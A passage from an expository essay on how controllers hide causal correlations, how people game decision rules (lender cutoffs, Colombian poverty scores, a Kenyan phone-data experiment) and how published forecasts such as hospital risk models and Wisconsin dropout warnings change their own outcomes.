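In the house, $O$ is the heating, $P$ the indoor temperature, $R$ the target, $D$ the weather and $k$ a constant that sets how quickly the controller reacts. With a fixed target and randomly varying disturbances, the correlation between $O$ and $P$ was 0.002 over a million time steps, even though each directly affects the other. The correlation between $O$ and $D$ was −0.999, although the controller doesn't measure $D$ and responds only to the gap between $P$ and $R$.

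The correlation between $O$ and $P$ vanishes because the gap sets how fast the heating changes, not its level. Heating that stays within limits must rise through any given level about as often as it falls through it, so over a long period its level has no correlation with its rate of change, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this.

Measuring most of the weather helps only a little. In another simulation, Kennaway assumed that an observer could measure disturbances that accounted for 90% of the weather's variance. The sum of the heating and all the disturbances equals the indoor temperature exactly, but the sum of the heating and the measured disturbances had a correlation of only 0.13 with it. The controller kept the temperature so steady that the unmeasured tenth of the weather's variance was much larger than the variance of the temperature.

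Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume "faithfulness", which roughly means that causally connected variables will be correlated. People who use these methods accept the assumption because they expect the separate effects of one variable on another to cancel exactly only by coincidence. Kennaway objects that controllers routinely make influences cancel, and that living things and societies are full of controllers.

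The absence of a correlation doesn't show that the heating works, either. Thick walls might keep a house at a steady temperature even if the furnace is broken. An investigator can learn more by disturbing the house, for instance by opening a window. If the temperature barely moves and the furnace starts working harder, a controller is probably at work. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle, and it has to affect the right thing. Kennaway notes that a candle placed next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat responds only to its own temperature.

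Milton Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one. His argument relies on the identity

$$MV=Py$$

where $M$ is the quantity of money, $V$ its velocity (how often it changes hands), $P$ the price level and $y$ output. While velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, the Fed kept money growth at 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, money growth rose to 7.5% a year, and inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout. Anyone who looked only at money and prices might have concluded that money no longer affected inflation. Friedman concluded that the Fed had learned to adjust money so as to offset the changes in velocity.

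His figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Economists calculate velocity as $Py/M$, so if something else had kept prices and output growing steadily, faster money growth would automatically have lowered the calculated velocity.

Friedman did not draw the statistical lesson himself, but the economics blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative named it "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, the blog describes a passenger who knows nothing about cars and watches a driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speedometer hardly moves, so the passenger might think that neither affects speed.

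The pattern lasts only as long as the controller works and has a fixed target. When Kennaway let the target vary as much as the disturbances, the correlation between $O$ and $P$ rose from zero to 0.72. In the house, this would happen if the family kept changing the thermostat setting. If the furnace jams at one level, the indoor temperature starts to follow the weather degree for degree, which nobody would have predicted from years of earlier records. The same happens if the weather changes too fast for the furnace to respond. If the furnace can add at most 25°C, the house stays at 20°C when it is −5°C outdoors but falls to 15°C when it is −10°C.

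### Predicting from a goal

Knowing a controller's target can be more useful for prediction than a long record of its behaviour. Suppose the family in the house with the perfect thermostat lights a wood stove that adds 5°C. On a 5°C day, someone relying on the past relationship between weather and heating would predict that the furnace will add 15°C, bringing the house to 25°C. Someone who knows that the thermostat keeps the house at 20°C will correctly predict that the furnace will add only 10°C.

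This method should work for any system that reliably reaches the same result in different circumstances. One broad definition counts a physical system as optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. The house, its furnace and its thermostat together meet this definition, which doesn't require anything like a mind or a separate part that optimises the rest.

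*Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition include cases like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, although most people are interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. Kennaway describes a narrower class, control systems, which use a source of energy to hold something at its target. A steady push keeps the ball away from the bottom of the bowl for as long as the push lasts, whereas the controller in Kennaway's simulation responds to a steady disturbance by changing its output until the controlled quantity is back at its target.

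*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (the way they choose actions) if their actions affected the world differently. Read literally, this seems to exclude a simple thermostat. If an electrician connected its "heat" signal to an air conditioner, the thermostat would cool a cold house indefinitely, whereas a person who pressed a button marked "heat" and felt cold air would soon try another button. The paper uses this definition to derive an algorithm that finds agents from data, because people who analyse the safety of AI systems have often simply assumed which parts of a system are agents.

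The definition also indicates where the Lucas critique should apply. Lucas's households and firms are agents in this sense, because a new policy changes what they gain from spending or investing, and they change their decisions in response. A thermostat, by contrast, follows the same rule under new conditions, so anyone who knows that rule can predict what it will do after the electrician's visit. Knowing only its target isn't enough.

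An observer may be able to foresee the result a skilled agent will achieve without foreseeing its actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives the example of a chess spectator who can be confident that Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker player without knowing what Kasparov will play. If the spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a trillion. The spectator would need to play about as well as Kasparov to find his moves, but can predict the winner just by knowing that Kasparov is trying to win and is the stronger player. A prediction about the result is therefore little help to someone who needs to know how the agent will achieve it.

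Extrapolating from past behaviour is often good enough when conditions stay the same. A commuter who has driven over the same bridge on 200 mornings will probably do so tomorrow, whatever the reason. Suppose the bridge route takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 30. If roadworks add 15 minutes to the bridge route, extrapolation would still predict the bridge, but someone who knows that the commuter wants to get to work quickly will predict the alternative.

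That prediction is wrong if the commuter uses the bridge because it is the shortest route in miles, or because there is a good bakery on the far side. All three goals fit the 200 mornings equally well, and only a change in conditions can distinguish them. *Defining optimization* describes the extreme version of this problem, in which one could claim that any system was optimising for exactly what it ended up doing. The paper doesn't treat this as a serious threat to its definitions, but such a goal is useless for prediction because it can be stated only afterwards. An inferred goal deserves some trust if it is simple and has already predicted behaviour under conditions different from those it was inferred from.

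Sometimes a system has no single goal. Suppose a house has a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C, both equally powerful. On a 20°C day, both run at full power and cancel each other out, so the house stays at 20°C. If it warms up to 21°C outside, the house does too. Between 18°C and 22°C, the house's temperature follows the weather as if neither machine were there, and nobody could work this out from either setting alone. Governments and companies can behave similarly when their departments pursue different aims.

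Even when an agent's goal is known and consistent, predicting its behaviour also requires knowing what it believes and what it can do. Lucas assumed he knew what people wanted, but he still could not predict how they would respond to a policy intended to fool them. A lender can be fairly sure that applicants want their loans approved and will try to raise their scores if they learn how the lender calculates them. To predict how well its scores will then indicate repayment, the lender also needs to know what applicants can change, how much money or effort each change takes, and whether it makes them more likely to repay.

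## People who adapt to the rule that judges them

Strategic classification is a model of people who spend money or effort to change their measured features and get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could count books when it chooses its pupils. But once parents hear of the rule, they can raise the count by buying cheap books that nobody will read.

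### A game with two moves

The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule $f$, with $f(x)=1$ for features it accepts and $f(x)=0$ for features it rejects. Each person then chooses new features in response. In the version that Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, someone who starts with features $x$ picks

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\ \big[f(x')-c(x,x')\big]$$

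where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, and acceptance is worth 1. Nobody pays more than 1 to get in, and nobody who already qualifies pays anything. The decision-maker wants to maximise $P(f(\Delta(x))=y)$, its accuracy after people have responded, rather than $P(f(x)=y)$, its accuracy on the features they started with.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a rule and followers then choose their best response, so the leader can work out how they would respond to each possible rule before publishing one.

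Suppose ten applicants start at each whole-number score from 0 to 99, and those who start at 60 or more will repay. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.1, so nobody buys more than ten points. (Applicants who would exactly break even do buy them.)

If the lender sets a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 59 raises their score to 60. The lender makes 500 loans, and 100 of them default. Nobody has a score in the fifties any more, and of the 110 people who now have a score of exactly 60, only 10 will repay. In the lender's old records, everyone with a score of 60 repaid.

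Reaching a cutoff of 70 is too expensive for anyone who started below 60. The lender now approves exactly the 400 applicants who will repay, as it would have if nobody had adapted. But the hundred who started between 60 and 69 have to buy up to ten points each to prove they are creditworthy. Applicants spend 55 in total on extra points under either cutoff, although the people spending it will default under the lower cutoff and repay under the higher one.

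### Who pays for accuracy

Milli and colleagues measure this side effect with social burden, the average of the least that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

$$B(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\ \Big|\ y=1\Big]$$

The table gives the burden in the lender's case.

| Cutoff | Bad loans | Creditworthy applicants refused | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
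| 65 | 50 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | 0.30 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the conflict is general if looking like a better risk always takes more effort or money and looking like a worse one takes none. Every rule then works like a cutoff, and only a cutoff higher than the ordinary one can be more accurate under gaming. A higher cutoff requires someone to spend more effort or money, so any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary cutoff has a higher social burden.

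Earlier work on strategic classification mostly sought the most accurate rule, which in this example is a cutoff of 70. Milli and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should often choose a less strict rule. A cutoff of 65 avoids half the bad loans and imposes about a quarter of the burden. It can also remain stable. At that cutoff, 110 applicants score exactly 65 and 60 of them will repay, so a lender that looked at its new data would have no reason to start refusing them.

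The best compromise depends on how much harm the mistakes do. For example, people who need aid after a disaster may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use up money that others need. A charity might therefore want some protection against gaming but not the maximum.

### When adapting costs some people more

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that researchers typically assume that changing a score is equally hard for everyone and that the decision-maker knows how hard it is. Under these assumptions, if everyone can raise their score by ten points, the lender can restore its accuracy by raising the cutoff by ten.

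The lender can't do this if applicants pay different amounts to raise their scores. Suppose half the applicants at each score pay 0.2 per point, so they can afford to raise their scores by only five points. A cutoff of 70 then shuts out 25 creditworthy applicants from this group. A cutoff of 65 lets them in, along with 25 applicants from the other group who will default. Every cutoff in between also produces 25 mistakes, so the lender can only choose how many are bad loans and how many are unfair refusals.

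With a cutoff of 65, every creditworthy applicant in both groups gets a loan, but the average burden of qualifying is twice as large in the high-cost group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that accepting qualified people at equal rates does not guarantee a small gap in social burden.

Milli and colleagues prove that raising the cutoff tends to widen this gap. The gap can widen even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, if qualified people in one group tend to start with lower scores. For instance, grammatical mistakes in a job application may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant who learned the language as an adult may make them too.

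Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so each rise in the cutoff increased the calculated gap in burden between them. The scores are real, but they assumed a fixed cost for each point gained. The calculation therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

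### Gaming and improvement

In the lender's case, buying points is gaming, which changes a person's features but not the true outcome, here repayment. Improvement changes the outcome as well. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on cases where a response to the rule can be desirable, as when an exam leads students to study.

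The best cutoff can depend on whether applicants become more likely to repay or only raise their scores. Suppose applicants with scores in the fifties raise them by learning to manage their money, and then repay their loans. A cutoff of 60 gives the lender 500 good loans. Raising it to 70 would turn away 100 people who would have become good borrowers, and make another 100 spend money for no benefit.

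Old records can't settle the question. Suppose 10% of past borrowers who had taken a budgeting course defaulted, compared with 20% of the others. The course may have taught them something, or organised people may be more likely to take courses. Both explanations fit the records. People who enrol to get a loan will default 10% of the time if the course works for everyone, but still 20% of the time if it only attracts organised people. As with the barometer, an experiment would show which is correct, in this case by offering the course to randomly chosen applicants.

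The effect of changing a feature may depend on how the person changes it. An applicant can reduce a card balance by paying it off or by moving the debt to a relative, and the lender sees the same number in both cases. A model that contains only a visible score can't represent this difference. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) allows for it by also giving each applicant a hidden state, qualified or unqualified.

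Gaming can occasionally make a rule more accurate. Suppose two loan applicants both score 60, but only one will repay. Each extra point costs that applicant 0.05 and the other 0.2. Reaching a cutoff of 70 would cost them 0.5 and 2 respectively, so only the good borrower does it. The lender can now distinguish two people whose original scores were identical. Björkegren and colleagues found the same effect in simulations where ease of gaming was correlated with the outcome the rule was meant to predict.

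### Poverty scores in Colombia

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a poverty score between 0 (poorest) and 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover analysed these records for about 18 million urban residents.

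Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over time.

Camacho and Conover considered several innocent explanations. They ran the formula on all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers, and it produced no such drop. They also found no drop when they applied it to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits to gain from their answers, so the 1999 recession is an unlikely cause. They did not find that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time.

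Much of the cheating seems to have happened in government offices. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had given suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheats must have changed the answers rather than the final number.

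The drop at the threshold was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. This fits newspaper reports that politicians traded eligibility for votes. By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, which cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The timing is strong evidence that the formula's release made cheating easier, though the release was not an experiment. Households may have cheated as well, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview. But the standard model, in which each person spends money or effort to change their own features, doesn't fit an official who can change the answers of thousands of families at once. An estimate of cheating based only on what families could fake themselves would have been far too low.

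### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule designed to work even when people try to game it. The 1,557 people they recruited in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Many Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a loan. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them.

Their model assumes that a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour, such as a phone call, and that the cost of faking it grows with the square of the change. Someone whose natural level is $x_0$ then chooses the $x$ that maximises

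$$\beta x-\frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$$

which gives $x=x_0+\beta/c$. People shift their behaviour more when the rule gives it more weight, and less when it is harder to fake. An ordinary regression ignores this and fits $\beta$ to natural behaviour. The robust version fits it to the behaviour that $\beta$ itself will cause:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i}\left[y_i-\beta_0-\beta\left(x_{0,i}+\frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right]^2$$

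If $c_i$ is the same for everyone, the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs the shift, just as the lender could raise its cutoff by ten points. If $c_i$ varies between people, the method puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake and more on the rest.

To estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time. Each US cent they offered per text message produced about 25 extra texts a week. Calls were harder to fake than texts, and the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that incoming calls were more than twice as hard to fake as outgoing ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th.

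In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if the app classified them as, for instance, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them an ordinary or a robust rule and either showed or hid its weights. The table gives the typical error in the payments, combined across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights shown |
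|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule's weights raised its error by 23%. When the researchers disclosed the robust rule, its error was only 8% higher than that of the ordinary rule with hidden weights. They treat the 8% as an upper limit on how much transparency increases error in this setting, because a hidden rule might leak.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than most, but each figure is based on only 216 to 252 weekly observations. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was about 5% when the rules were disclosed. The ordinary income rule explained only about 2% of the variation in income before anyone gamed it, so no lender would have wanted to use it, and the experiment is better evidence about resistance to gaming than about the value of phone data.

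The experiment also tests the assumption that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Participants who saw the weights of the income rules made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, both of which the ordinary rule rewarded. Those who did not see the weights seemed to do the opposite. But these changes are all within the margin of error, so the evidence that people gamed a whole rule is much weaker than the evidence that they would send texts for money.

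### Robust rules, secrecy and costly features

A robust rule depends on accurate estimates of what people can fake. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), researchers usually estimate how hard a change is with a formula for the statistical distance between the old and new features. That distance may not match how hard the change actually is for people. For example, it wouldn't show that Kenyans find incoming calls harder to fake than outgoing ones.

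Few organisations can run an experiment like the Kenyan one, but rougher estimates may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how participants would respond to payments. The costs implied by their guesses were too low but correlated with the measured costs at 0.75. The 2026 appendix reports a similar exercise with hypothetical survey questions. If participants knew the weights, a robust income rule based on the survey would have an expected error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one based on measured costs and $3.88 for an ordinary rule. These figures are predictions from the researchers' model, not results from a new field test.

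Hardt and colleagues also tested their robust classifier using data on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their assumed costs were somewhat wrong and there was only a small amount of gaming.

Hardt and colleagues' method is simple if the difficulty of acquiring a set of features doesn't depend on what a person starts with. Anyone who games the rule then acquires the easiest features it accepts, so the decision-maker loses nothing by also accepting everyone whose features are harder to acquire. The decision-maker only has to choose a minimum difficulty, which a computer can do quickly from past cases. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard when that assumption is dropped, so no fast method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

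Protection against gaming can backfire if few people game. Suppose again that every applicant could buy ten points, but only some know how. Raising the cutoff from 60 reduces the lender's mistakes only if more than half of the applicants know how. If exactly half do, every cutoff from 60 to 70 produces 50 mistakes, so raising it within that range only adds to the burden. Milli and colleagues suggest starting with the ordinary cutoff and raising it gradually as people learn. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations.

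Secrecy slows this learning. The Kenyan results suggest that secrecy works, at least for a while, because both rules did better when participants could not see the weights. Hardt and colleagues object that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. The law may also limit secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues point to European data protection law, which requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

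Colombia replaced its poverty formula in 2003 and kept the new one secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that still found manipulation by individuals. Even without the exact weights, people can guess that they should hide a television. Secrecy also discourages improvement, since applicants who don't know what counts can't work on it. An organisation can combine secrecy with a robust rule, which had the lowest error in Kenya and would do less damage than an ordinary rule if it leaked.

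Features that are hard to fake offer another kind of protection, but standard statistical methods may not select them. In one simulation, Björkegren and colleagues applied a common method for simplifying models to one that included a highly predictive feature that was easy to fake and a less predictive one that was hard to fake. The method dropped the hard-to-fake feature first because the training data contained no gaming.

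Acquiring a feature can also burden honest people. Standardised tests can cost university applicants hundreds of dollars, and Milli and colleagues suggest that a university might drop the tests if they barely improve its admissions decisions. Ideally, qualified people would already have the feature, and others would find it hard to acquire.

Some economists prefer to use only features that are structurally related to the outcome. If a feature causes the outcome, people who work to change it may improve. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats features as either impossible to fake or worthless, when people can fake most features with some effort.

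## Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts while the facts behind the forecast stay the same. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. By contrast, an applicant who moves a debt to a relative changes the lender's data but not the chance of repayment.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give hospital examples of a self-defeating and a self-fulfilling prediction, neither of which involves a patient trying to influence a score. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the second, a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, so doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies.

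### Publishing a forecast that comes true

In 1928, Morgenstern objected that an authoritative economic forecast invalidates itself. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather, even if people change their plans because of it.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, argued that a public prediction can still be right if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change what happens, from private ones, which affect nothing.

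Let $p$ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and let the response function $R(p)$ give the outcome after publication, also between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if $R(p)=p$. If $R$ is continuous, this must happen for at least one $p$, because $R(p)-p$ is at least zero when $p=0$ and at most zero when $p=1$. On a graph of outcome against forecast, such a $p$ is where the curve of $R$ meets the diagonal on which the two are equal.

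For example, a newspaper forecasts what share of a town will go to the beach on Sunday, and the response is

$$R(p)=0.8-0.6p$$

Suppose 80% of people go to the beach when they expect it to be empty, and fewer go when they expect a crowd. If a newspaper forecasts that a fraction $p$ will go, the fraction who go is $0.8-0.6p$. With no published forecast, people expect an empty beach, so a private forecast of 80% is correct. If the newspaper prints that forecast, only 32% go. A published forecast is correct only when $p=0.8-0.6p$, which gives $p=0.5$. If the newspaper prints 50%, 50% go.

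A published election poll can raise or lower the leading candidate's vote, because some voters like to back a winner (the bandwagon effect) and others like to help a loser (the underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a published poll. If each percentage point above 50 in the poll adds 0.2 points to the candidate's vote, the correct public forecast is 56.25%. If each point subtracts 0.2 points, the correct forecast is about 54.2%.

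Publication can therefore spoil a good forecast, as Morgenstern argued, but he was wrong that it must spoil every forecast. The argument shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the newspaper has to know $R$, and it learns only one point on the curve each Sunday. If $R$ rises with the forecast, there may be several forecasts that would each come true if published, and the forecaster has to choose between them.

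There may also be no correct forecast if $R$ is not continuous. Suppose everyone in a club comes to its party if the published forecast is under 60% attendance, and nobody comes otherwise. Attendance will be either 100% or 0%, and forecasting either one produces the other, so no forecast is right. The graph of $R$ jumps across the diagonal at 60% without touching it.

Large crowds tend to smooth out such jumps, because people differ in how much crowding they tolerate. If the members' limits are spread evenly from 50% to 70%, a forecast of about 58% comes true. For a single person, the jump often remains. Suppose a hospital arranges follow-up care for every patient with a forecast risk of at least 30%, and one patient has a 40% risk of returning without this care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast of 30% or more leads to follow-up, which lowers the risk to 20%, while any lower forecast leaves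 the risk at 40%. No single forecast is right, but the hospital could correctly forecast a 40% risk without follow-up and a 20% risk with it.

### Random forecasts and honest but useless ones

The hospital's forecast is an example of outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the features behind the prediction. A forecast of heart disease may lead to treatment, but it can't change the patient's age or smoking history. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) models this process by drawing a person's features $x$ from a fixed distribution, then a prediction $p$ from the forecaster's rule $f(x)$, and then an outcome $y$ that depends on both $x$ and $p$.

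Forecasts can be accurate on average even when the response jumps, if the forecaster may choose them at random. The club could publish 59% for about 59.4% of its parties, chosen at random, and 60% for the others. The average forecast and the average attendance would then both be 59.4%.

Perdomo's general requirement is that a forecast passes a whole collection of checks. Each check is a function $c(x,p)$, and for every one of them

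$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,p)\,(y-p)]\,\big|\leq\varepsilon$$

If $c$ is always 1, the average forecast must be close to the average outcome. If $c$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the two averages must be close among smokers.

One algorithm achieves this without using any knowledge of how people respond. For each new person, it tries possible forecasts $p$. For each $p$, it adds up the errors $y_i-p_i$ from earlier cases, giving more weight to similar people who received forecasts close to $p$. If the sum is positive, those earlier forecasts were too low. The algorithm picks the $p$ at which the errors cancel, or uses 0 or 1 if there is none. After $n$ people, the forecaster keeps all $n$ versions of the rule and picks one at random for each future case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many people.

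This is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the 1954 answer, but it has gaps. It assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own forecast, so it doesn't cover beaches or traffic jams, where everyone's forecast matters. The algorithm also covers only checks that change gradually with the forecast. A club member who kept records would soon notice that the room is always full after a forecast of 59% and always empty after one of 60%, but a check that treats the two forecasts almost alike would miss this.

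Even a forecast that passes every check of this kind can be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an outcome is $p+0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 50%, and $p-0.01$ if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more passes the checks, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Always announcing 0%, or always announcing 100%, has an error of only 0.01. The error falls because the announcement pushes the outcome towards an extreme, not because the forecaster has learned more about anyone. If the outcome is leaving school with a diploma, announcing 0% is as accurate as announcing 100%, but it does enormous harm because it leaves each student with only a 1% chance of graduating.

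### When a useful warning looks wrong

In the hospital example, an auditor would find that only 20% of patients with a forecast risk of 40% were readmitted. The forecast would seem to be twice the true risk, although the model's warnings had prevented half of the readmissions. If doctors withdrew treatment from 100 patients with a 90% forecast risk of death and all of them died, the forecast would look nearly perfect, although ten of them would have lived with treatment.

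A harmful model can even appear to improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital gives it to patients who gain nothing and withholds it from those who would benefit.

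Medical researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random patient who survives above a random patient who dies, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The paper's example has no survival figures, so the ones below are invented, with equal numbers of patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
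|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 50% | 50% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 45% | 35% |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The AUC rises because decisions based on the model have moved the two groups further apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects or large differences in how the groups responded. These theoretical results use no patient data. They show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

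A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows how doctors made decisions before. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means when there are two groups of patients and the old policy treated either everyone or nobody:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
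| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdrew every model with a falling AUC would therefore get rid of some that were saving lives.

Checking calibration instead doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match outcome rates, so that, for example, 30% of the patients with a forecast of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment decisions in their setting. If each group's forecast matched its old outcome rate and still matches the new one, the rate hasn't changed. For each group, either doctors treat it as before or the change in treatment didn't affect its outcome rate.

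This proof doesn't hold as it stands when there are more than two groups. Two kinds of patient might both get a forecast of 30%, and the new policy could help one and harm the other by the same amount. The model would then stay calibrated even though it had changed many outcomes. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model built to be right only after deployment, like the newspaper's forecast of 50%.

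### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Every year, it gave each state-school pupil in grades 5 to 8 a predicted chance of graduating from high school on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Schools could look up both online, and the department recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first. A high-risk label was meant to prompt help that would make the pupil more likely to graduate on time than predicted.

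*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports graduation rates for about 215,000 students who had received predictions in grade 8. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The labels sorted students by risk, but this doesn't show that they helped anyone. If the warnings had worked perfectly, the three groups might have graduated at similar rates, which would have made the predictions look inaccurate.

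Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the labels by comparing students on either side of the cut-offs between them. For most students, the high-risk label applied below a predicted chance of graduating of about 75.5%, and the moderate label from there to about 81.5%. Students at 75.4% and 75.6% are practically alike apart from their labels, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off is evidence that the label matters. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side, using only students within one percentage point of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

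| Change of label | Students | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The estimates also apply only to students near a cut-off, and they compare one label with another, not a school that uses the system with one that doesn't.

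The predictions were consistently too pessimistic. Among white students with a predicted graduation chance of about 35%, for instance, about 80% graduated. Labels may have helped students far below the cut-off more than those near it, but this 45-point gap is far larger than any effect in the table, so most of it was probably due to a fault in the predictions rather than to the warnings.

The study can't show why the effect was small or absent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Schools may have done little for high-risk students, or what they did may not have worked.

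Randomised trials of other warning systems have not been much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, in which roughly half the schools adopted a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the trial found no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could have chosen whom to help just as effectively from information about schools and districts, without predicting anything about individual students.

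### Measuring the effect of a forecast

Comparing people who received different predictions is usually a misleading way to measure the effect of those predictions. High-risk students in Wisconsin graduated far less often than low-risk ones, but at least part of that difference arose because the model gave the high-risk label to students who were already more likely to drop out.

Analysts can try to separate the influence of the prediction $p$ from that of the inputs $x$ by recording every prediction and estimating how the outcome depends on both $x$ and $p$. An ordinary model uses only $x$. The records are necessary for this analysis but may not be enough to separate the two influences.

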